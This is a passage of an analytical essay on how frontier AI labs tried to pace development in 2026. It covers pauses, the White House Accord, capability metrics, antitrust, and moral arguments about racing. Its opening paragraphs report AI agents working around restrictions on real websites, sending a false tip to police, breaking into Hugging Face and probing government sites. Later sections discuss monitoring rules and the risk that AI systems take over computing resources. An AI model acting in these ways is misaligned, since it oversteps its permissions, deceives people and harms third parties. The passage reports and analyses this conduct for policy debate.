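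In October Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction. The suspension loosens the coupling that worries Perrow, because a model that can't reach the internet can't do much damage there before someone notices. But tests without internet access may reveal less about how a model behaves in ordinary use.

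Detection was slower. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. It took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called unacceptable.

OpenAI's pause in August is the clearest case of a lab giving up speed. OpenAI confirmed on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, so this was much less than a halt to development.

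OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a separate model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack abilities in OpenAI's safety framework. Forlini reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. The company therefore seems to have kept a written pledge when doing so was expensive. 刘 (2026) noted in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and that some investors were already disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's.

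刘 also quotes sceptics who suspected that the pause was marketing or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders couldn't rule this out. Two weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra widely but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic didn't pause in response, arguing that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that would make a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

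Under a new OpenAI procedure that may matter more than the two weeks, automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Unless staff can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test. They therefore have to show that it is safe to continue, whereas Boisjoly and his colleagues had to prove that a launch was dangerous. The rule applies to training and testing, though, and a company is under far more pressure to meet a release date.

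OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Two pauses in three months show that the company can stop when it finds a problem, but it's unclear from them whether its models are getting safer, because better monitoring would also uncover more incidents.

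## The labs' attempt to slow down together

OpenAI lost time to its rivals during its pauses. In the second half of 2026, leaders of the main American labs looked for a way to slow down together, so that no company would fall behind by being careful. By early December they had endorsed the idea, signed a safety accord with President Trump and begun to exchange figures on their models, but they hadn't agreed on any limit to the speed of development.

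### From a petition to an endorsement

The attempt began on 28 July with "Pacing the Frontier", the employee statement. The signers wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing the whole field, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy analyst who had spoken to many signers and said they wanted the option of a slowdown, not an immediate pause.

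The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks so many people could sign because the request was this modest. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind lab. Judging by LinkedIn, these were about 10, 3 and 2 percent of each company's staff. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, was conspicuously missing.

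On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs should slow down, for two reasons. He said that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of AI systems might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment. In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers. He now thought that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

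He proposed three steps, which labs and governments could take in any order:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** Each lab gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. **Democratic coordination:** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
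3. **Global coordination:** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Evaluators could show a lab's rivals whether it was keeping a promise to slow down, though they don't slow the lab down by themselves.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three competitors endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that labs needed to pace frontier development, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Late that night David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to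 get rules that favour the companies they govern.

### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text, most of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

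1. **Internal controls:** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal checking team:** A team inside the company confirms that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor:** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
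4. **A board committee:** Independent directors receive reports from the staff and the auditors and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to update safety standards, and they accepted that laws might eventually require these measures.

The Accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, such an agreement wouldn't slow the race at all. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it only morally binding. The Accord also does little to build trust between labs. Each company finds its own auditor, whose reports go to that company's directors, so competitors can't use them to judge whether they can safely slow down.

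The signers disagreed about what they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) judged the Accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

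### Limits on speed and limits on ability

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

This time Anthropic also slowed down a little. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.) Amodei said the company would mainly use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

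About five hours after Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They doubt that alignment is enough, because even a perfectly aligned system might be too far beyond human understanding for people to control. Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026) reports that the limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve, but labs would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit.

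A limit on ability makes a lab wait until safeguards are ready before it builds the next model, whereas a simple speed limit lets it proceed once enough time has passed, whether or not safety research has succeeded. Because the wait for safeguards could be short or permanent, rivals would have a stronger reason to argue about whether the safeguards were ready.

### How to measure a model's ability

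A shared limit needs a measure that every lab accepts. Pachocki proposed perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. If a model assigns probability p to the correct next piece of text, its loss on that piece is −ln p. A 40 percent chance gives a loss of 0.92, and a 50 percent chance gives a loss of 0.69. The average loss over a large amount of text is the model's pretraining loss. Perplexity is e raised to that number, so the two always rank models in the same order.

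Pachocki published OpenAI's record in late November. The figures below, from 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), are on the logarithmic scale.

| OpenAI model | Loss |
|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5 (2022)** | 0.99 |
| **GPT-4 (2023)** | 0.91 |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra (2026)** | 0.76 |
| **Unreleased model (2026)** | 0.73 |

The loss fell further in 2026 than in the almost four years before. OpenAI's chart shows a question mark in place of the abilities of a model with a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki said he didn't know what those abilities would be and that OpenAI might not be testing for them.

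Publishing these numbers revealed OpenAI's progress to competitors. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. A METR employee thought perplexity was a better measure than computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, and so misses much of what makes models capable. Labs could also easily game a cap on loss, and the cap would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which it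 doesn't restrict.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an early estimate of how much progress a cap would miss. It compares openly available models whose base versions predicted text equally well. Newer ones still scored higher on a general index of ability, and their scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75). At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading labs, which might put far more into later training if a cap limited pretraining.

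A second approach is to measure how much of the research AI is doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking AI's share of research and development, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. Anthropic also published a snapshot of its own figures, which it expects to change if labs coordinate their pace. AI's share of the research relates more directly to the danger that worries Amodei than loss does, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's reporting until embedded evaluators can monitor the figures.

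### The law against agreements between competitors

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer, because customers then get less for their money. A pact to delay better AI models could look like such an agreement. Within about a week of Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The alleged coordination could have harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

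*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consumers drew on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that labs would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, while Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Public support for the same idea isn't necessarily an agreement, and American courts don't usually treat similar behaviour by competitors as illegal by itself. But the law makes trust harder to build, because each lab needs a clear commitment from the others before it can safely slow down, and clear mutual commitments are also the best evidence of an illegal pact.

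AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. Mowshowitz disagrees, and describes a waiver as the easiest practical first step because it would let labs talk to each other (Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Pick Your Poison*).

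The labs may not need a broad antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that they can already do more joint safety work than the debate suggests, and he describes several existing routes. Agreeing on how to test a model should also be legally safer than agreeing on when to build one. A law limiting the speed of development would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since companies that each obey a law have made no agreement with one another.

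### Checking compliance

Altman and Brockman, as quoted by 凤凰网, said that OpenAI increasingly has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs keep to the same standards. They gave the September pause as an example and said it had hurt OpenAI's competitive position.

Embedded evaluators could supply that information if every lab admitted them and let them report what they found. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk teams'. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with them. The Accord calls for less, since an outside auditor can assess a company's controls without lasting access to its staff and training. Even evaluators with employee-like access need employees to feel free to talk to them, and the dispute over OpenAI's dismissed researchers has put in doubt whether they do.

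Evaluators would also have to notice work that a company had moved out of sight. They could check a promise to delay pretraining fairly easily, because pretraining a frontier model uses a huge amount of computing power. It would be harder to check a promise not to use a new model to improve the next one, because the engineers building the next model may also use the new one for ordinary programming.

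### China's distance behind

Amodei argued that American labs can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they delay longer, he wrote, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

If Chinese labs keep their present speed, American labs can delay their own progress by no more than the length of their lead before Chinese labs catch up, however much or little they slow down. With a six-month lead, for example, if American labs slow to half speed, Chinese labs catch up after 12 months. By then, the Americans have made the progress they would otherwise have made in six, a delay of six months. If they slow to three-quarters speed, Chinese labs catch up after 24 months, and the delay is again six months.

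Amodei wants an extra year or two, but his second step can't provide that time by itself unless the American lead is at least that long. Otherwise, the labs would need an agreement with China or a longer lead, which is why he also supports export controls on chips. This calculation may be too pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn from American models and published research and might slow down too if the frontier advanced more slowly.

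American developers outside an agreement would create a similar problem. They could hire frustrated researchers and win customers who wanted the newest models. A voluntary pact among five labs is therefore less stable than a rule that covers all six.

### Can good practice spread by competition?

Anthropic's founders had hoped that competition itself would solve part of the problem through a "race to the top", in which good safety practices help a company gain staff, customers or standing, so rivals copy them.

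Amodei's main evidence comes from recruiting. He writes in his second essay that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many came because of one of its responsible practices. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. He says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He sometimes sees the same effect with customers and the media.

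This mechanism is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. It loosely fits the July statement, which a larger share of Anthropic's staff signed than of its rivals' staff, though people may have found it easier to sign at a company whose chief executive had signed. But Amodei names no practice and gives no figures in his account, and he has an interest in the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may name a practice to please Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

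Safety frameworks offer mixed evidence that a leading lab can raise other labs' safety standards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks after Anthropic did, although government pressure also played a part. Competitor clauses then spread among the same companies, so a leading lab can also influence others to weaken their commitments.

Competition probably works best at spreading practices that are visible and easy to adopt. A lab that wants a reputation for safety would publish a report on risks if the gain in reputation outweighed the effort. It wouldn't accept a year's delay, however much recruits admired it, if it would lose far more than the reputation was worth. The race to the top is therefore weakest at spreading long delays, which pacing needs most, and Amodei now asks for a law as well.

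Amodei admits that a company does the most to raise its rivals' standards when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence along with the race to the top. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

### What the labs did while they talked

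OpenAI gave up something of value when it delayed its share offering. Altman said in September that the company wouldn't go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The delay spared it some pressure from the stock market but didn't mean it planned to grow more slowly. By the day of the Accord, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that day it launched a range of products meant to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant.

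Anthropic went ahead with its own offering. Basu reports that the company's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a value above $2 trillion. Ten days after its shares began trading, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run. It had already sold the shares, so the postponement couldn't lower the sale price, but it could disappoint the new shareholders.

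Both companies also released stronger models during the autumn. This is consistent with Amodei's proposal, which allows training and progress to continue, and a lab needs income to pay for safety research. Still, a six-week delay is only about an eighth of the extra year he gave as the low end of what was needed.

Investors make a longer delay difficult. Axios reported in July that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI, so a substantial slowdown could hurt many people who don't own shares in a lab.

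### Dilemma, distrust or self-interest

In a prisoner's dilemma, labs would support a common limit, refuse to slow down much on their own and keep going even if a rival stopped. Much of the labs' behavior fits this pattern. The July signers asked for joint tools while their companies kept going, and Anthropic didn't join OpenAI's August pause, although it may have sincerely believed that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

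Other behaviour fits an assurance game better, because labs in that position would have reason to try to win one another's trust. Anthropic offered evaluators access before any rival had to do the same. OpenAI revealed figures that could help competitors, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's within about two weeks. But the labs gave up little by taking these steps compared with a long pause, and a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also want good measurements if it hoped for a rule with penalties.

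The suspicion that the labs wanted favourable rules has some support too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the race to slow down. A limit that kept the labs in their current order would benefit Anthropic as the leader. The endorsements also came less than two months before congressional elections, while Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The Accord was a mild result for the companies because it leaves them to police themselves.

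Amodei's legislative proposals are harder to explain this way. A company looking for easy rules would normally want one national law that overrides stricter state laws and limits its liability. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei asks for a federal law that lets states go further in most areas and leaves companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Audits and evaluators would still burden small competitors more than large ones, so even a sincere proposal could help Anthropic.

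Sacks's challenge doesn't settle the matter, because a lab that sincerely wanted a common limit might still refuse to slow down alone for fear that its rivals could take its place. Small unilateral steps are better evidence of sincerity, since a lab that only wanted favourable rules would have less reason to take them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each taken some since September, but neither has yet given up enough time to show what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

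## Is it right to race because others will?

Lab leaders who call for a slowdown still build the systems they warn about. Many of them say that somebody else would build those systems anyway, and probably with less care. The competitor clauses in safety frameworks rest on a similar idea. Written out in steps, the argument from replacement is:

1. Someone will build very capable AI whatever this lab does.
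2. If this lab held back, a less careful developer would take its place and do more harm.
3. The lab's presence doesn't speed up its rivals enough to cancel this benefit.
4. It is right to do whatever leads to the least harm, even if that means joining a dangerous activity.

A careful lab should therefore build the technology and try to stay in front.

Amodei makes the milder argument that a careful company can lower the total risk from AI, mainly through the race to the top described earlier. He denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be safe.

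### Would someone else build it?

The claim that someone else will build advanced AI can mean that they will build it eventually or just as soon. The first is much easier to believe. If a leading lab closed, its rivals could hire its researchers and rent its computers, but this would take time. Even a few months' delay could be useful for safety research.

The prediction can also make itself true, as in an assurance game, if every lab keeps going only because it expects the others to.

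In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) doubted that the nuclear arms race was a true prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side's choice can affect the other's. The United States and the Soviet Union could see many of each other's weapons and respond, so restraint by one might have led to restraint by the other. Parfit thought the same was true of many conflicts among small numbers of countries or companies. There are only a few frontier labs, so none can treat its rivals' plans as fixed, though a rival may respond to restraint by taking the market.

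### Would the replacement be worse?

In *Against Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, a young chemist who can't find work. George's health is poor, and his wife's job strains the family. An older colleague offers him a job researching chemical weapons. George objects to such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research more enthusiastically.

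A safety researcher deciding whether to join an existing lab is in a similar position to George, whose laboratory will employ one chemist in that post whatever he decides. The founder of a new lab is in a different position, because a new lab adds a competitor. George would also do less harm than his replacement by working less eagerly, whereas a lab that wants to stay in front has to work at least as hard as its most eager rivals.

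The argument also holds only if the replacement would be considerably more dangerous than the lab it replaces. Every lab knows its own precautions and intentions better than its rivals', so several labs may each sincerely believe they are the careful one, but they can't all be right.

### Does one more entrant speed everyone up?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first superintelligence has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if a careless lab builds it and a 20 percent chance if a careful lab does. If a careful lab joins a race among careless labs and has an even chance of finishing first, the risk falls from 40 percent to 30 percent.

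But the newcomer also gives the others a reason to hurry. If that raises both labs' risks by a third, the total risk is back at 40 percent and the careful lab hasn't reduced it. If the careful lab's own risk started at 30 percent instead of 20, an increase of only a seventh would cancel the benefit.

In Gan's model, adding a third lab raises the risk by about two-fifths, which would eliminate the benefit in both examples. But Gan assumes that all labs are equally careful, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model an extra team sometimes lowers the risk. Nobody has measured the effect for real labs.

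Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. But this part of the argument depends on how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, and we can't tell that from the company's record.

### Is making no difference an excuse?

Suppose a careful lab really would reduce the total harm by racing, as the argument says. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on everyone's well-being, would normally conclude that it should race, just as George should take the job. Williams objects that this leaves out integrity, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. He accepts that outcomes can matter. In his other case, a captain will shoot twenty prisoners unless a visitor, Jim, shoots one of them. Williams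 thought that Jim should probably shoot, but that this wasn't obvious.

Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to judging actions by their outcomes. In his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", he accepts that if an action truly changes nothing, its results can't make it wrong. But he thought people use this excuse far too easily.

In one of Glover's examples, 100 armed bandits each steal a villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, yet they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, however small. If ten labs each bring dangerous AI forward by a month, safety researchers lose ten months, and each lab is responsible for a tenth of the loss. Parfit adds that tiny chances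 matter when the stakes are high enough. Raising the chance of human extinction by one in a million would kill about 8,000 people on average.

Glover also considers a scientist who is offered weapons work that somebody else will do if the scientist refuses. Refusing could still have good side effects. The scientist could do something more useful, make the work less respectable among colleagues, and campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. One refusal may also make the next one easier, which Glover calls a spiral. By the same reasoning, a well-known researcher who leaves a lab may have an effect even if the lab quickly fills the post.

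But side effects don't always settle the matter. Glover admits that a scientist with little influence, a large family and no other prospects might have good reason to accept the job. He also criticises people who refuse mainly to keep their own hands clean, because others may suffer as a result. Still, the excuse is dangerous if it becomes popular. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, warns that people could use it to rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour.

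### Sharing responsibility for a disaster

Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changes whether the man dies, but Parfit says both act wrongly because together they kill him. By the same reasoning, if two labs each built a system that would cause a catastrophe, neither could excuse itself by saying the other would have caused one anyway.

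In another of Parfit's cases, X gives a man a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save someone else's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. Parfit thinks Y should do it. If X hadn't poisoned the man, Y wouldn't have killed him, so X alone is responsible for his death.

A careful lab that joins a race would like to be in Y's position. That depends on whether its systems would be safe if all its reckless rivals stopped and it carried on alone. If so, the danger comes from the rivals, but if its systems might still escape control, the lab is helping to create the danger. METR's reviewers thought that Anthropic's models posed little risk mainly because their abilities were limited, so Anthropic can't yet assume that much stronger models would be safe.

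Parfit also argued that a plausible moral theory can't defeat its own aims when everyone follows it. The replacement argument can fail this requirement, because if every lab thinks it is the careful one, they all race and the danger grows. Budolfson (2024) rejects Parfit's requirement in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*. If he is right, this problem counts against the replacement argument but doesn't refute it.

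### Do rivals' failures reduce a lab's duty?

A lab loses far more by pausing if its rivals keep going. Suppose it would lose 5 percent of its value if all the labs paused together, but half if it paused alone. It might accept a duty to pause but argue that it is obliged to accept only the 5 percent loss.

Liam Murphy's work offers some support for this. According to *Give Till It Hurts?*, he holds that a principle of beneficence (a duty to do good for others) shouldn't demand more of people when they expect others to do less. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, tests this view with a case in which two passers-by, Jane and John, find two children drowning, and each could easily save one. If John refuses, Murphy's view implies that Jane isn't obliged to save the second child.

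Horton finds this very hard to accept. He agrees it is unfair to ask Jane to do John's share, but thinks the strength of this objection depends on the size of the extra burden. A small burden can't outweigh a child's life, though a very large one might. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) adds that people in need shouldn't have to suffer for others' failings either, and they stand to lose much more.

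*Moral demands in nonideal theory* (Murphy, 2000) doesn't extend the idea of fair shares to the rule against killing, where "we are not in it together, but each on our own". A lab endangers bystanders if it builds a system that might kill them, so its duty to them doesn't shrink when its rivals misbehave. Even if Murphy's principle excused a lab from a large sacrifice, it wouldn't give the lab a reason to add to the danger.

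### People who die while cures wait

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Advanced AI might eventually prevent many of these deaths, so delaying it could also mean more deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

He supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by making everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it now gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years. This is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 percent. If success gave people only 60 more years on average, x would have to be below 33 percent.

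Those figures compare launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk over time. In his simplest version, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk at the start, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the result is negative, it is best not to wait. The table applies this formula.

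| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | None | 8.8 years |
| **10%** | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| **50%** | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| **90%** | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Even a calculation that counts the deaths caused by delay can therefore support a longer slowdown than the one or two years Amodei wants. If the risk starts at 20 percent and halves every year, it is best to wait until it falls to about 3.4 percent. In more detailed versions, Bostrom finds that a pause is usually most useful late in development, when researchers can study the actual system, and he suggests moving quickly until then. He notes that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight shortens the best delay.

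The paper considers only the interests of people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations will think extinction much worse and accept a longer delay. Another weakness of the surgery comparison is that a patient can consent, but most people have no say in what a lab does. Some cures might also come from specialised systems that are much less dangerous than superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that effective anti-ageing treatments could make much longer delays worthwhile.

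*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic expected people to quote it in favour of speed anyway. The reply was that the paper examines one moral view, which might form part of a more plausible one. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström regards the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

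### Power in few hands, or in the wrong ones

Slowing down could also concentrate power. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security would move AI work from companies to the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of coups. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a powerful system of control that governments could abuse.

But racing can concentrate power too. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports Ord's view that if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, the first lab to reach that point could gain a lead worth many years of normal progress. So whether a slowdown spreads or concentrates power depends on its terms. A limit that also covered military projects would address much of Bostrom's concern, but would be harder to negotiate and verify.

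Amodei's main objection to a full stop is that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Bostrom likewise warns that a pause could move the work to less cooperative countries or secret programmes. These risks are a good reason for democracies not to stop for years while everyone else continues, but a much weaker reason to go as fast as possible, because a country with a lead can use some of it to work on safety and still finish first. Bostrom considers using a lead this way one of the more attractive kinds of pause, but notes that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead.

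A longer pause would need an agreement. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend their large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle. Ord thinks that an agreement not to build superintelligence is more likely than most people assume, because stronger systems will make the danger easier to see. He expects a deal on self-improving AI to be harder to reach soon, which is a problem if the danger comes before there is clear evidence of it.

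### The unilateralist's curse

A well-meaning group can act too hastily if any one member can act for all of them. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When several people can each take the same irreversible step, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens, and that person is the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

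Suppose publishing a model for anyone to download would do more harm than good. Five labs have the model, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly thinking publication is safe. If each lab acts on its own judgment, the chance that at least one publishes the model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. Following a majority vote would lower the chance of publication to about 6 percent.

If only one lab thinks a release is safe, it should therefore take the others' restraint as evidence that it may be wrong. In this example, if it holds back, there is a 41 percent chance that none of the other four labs publishes the model, so it can't assume that someone else soon will anyway.

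The curse applies much less to a lab that pauses alone, because its rivals can carry on. The lab can also restart if the pause was a mistake, though it may have lost ground. But if any single party can stop everyone, the curse leads to too much restraint. If five labs could each veto a beneficial release, and each had a 20 percent chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would block it 67 percent of the time. A state that sabotages a rival's project on its own judgement can make the same kind of mistake.

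Voting isn't a complete remedy either. The 6 percent figure assumes that the labs make independent mistakes, but they share much of the same evidence and the same commercial reasons to release, so most of them may make the same mistake.

### Who may set the pace?

Karpf objects to letting company leaders decide. He believes Amodei's concern is sincere but secondary to his commercial ambitions. He thinks all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, and he expects the company to revise them if they get in its way.

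Karpf's most specific criticism is of embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because governments require them and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if evaluators earned as much, the money would come from people with a stake in the company, and if they earned a fifth of that, they would eventually apply to work there. He is reminded of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

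The evidence so far is mixed. METR sharply criticised Anthropic's risk report in October, although Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Government inspectors would have the real authority that private evaluators lack, which is Karpf's main concern. But the pay problem would remain, since governments also struggle to match the labs' salaries. Governments also have their own interests, especially if they see AI as a contest with other countries.

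Others suspect the labs of seeking rules that protect them from competition. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, since audits burden small companies more than large ones and a limit on the pace of AI development may keep the leading lab ahead.

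But a proposal can benefit the company that makes it and still be right. The phase-out of CFCs helped the companies that sold substitutes, and it also protected the ozone layer. Self-interest may even help get good rules adopted. Parfit observes that establishing a common rule is itself a kind of dilemma, because everyone benefits from the rule whether or not they helped bring it about. A company that expects to gain from a rule has a reason to push for it when others would not.

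A company's motive matters most when outsiders have to take its word. They can't easily judge a lab's claim that an unreleased model, its own or a rival's, is too dangerous to publish, whereas they can see for themselves whether a proposed law exempts small firms or makes large ones pay for the harm they cause. A lab can propose rules and supply evidence, but if it also decides when the rules apply, its rivals and the public have little reason to trust the result.
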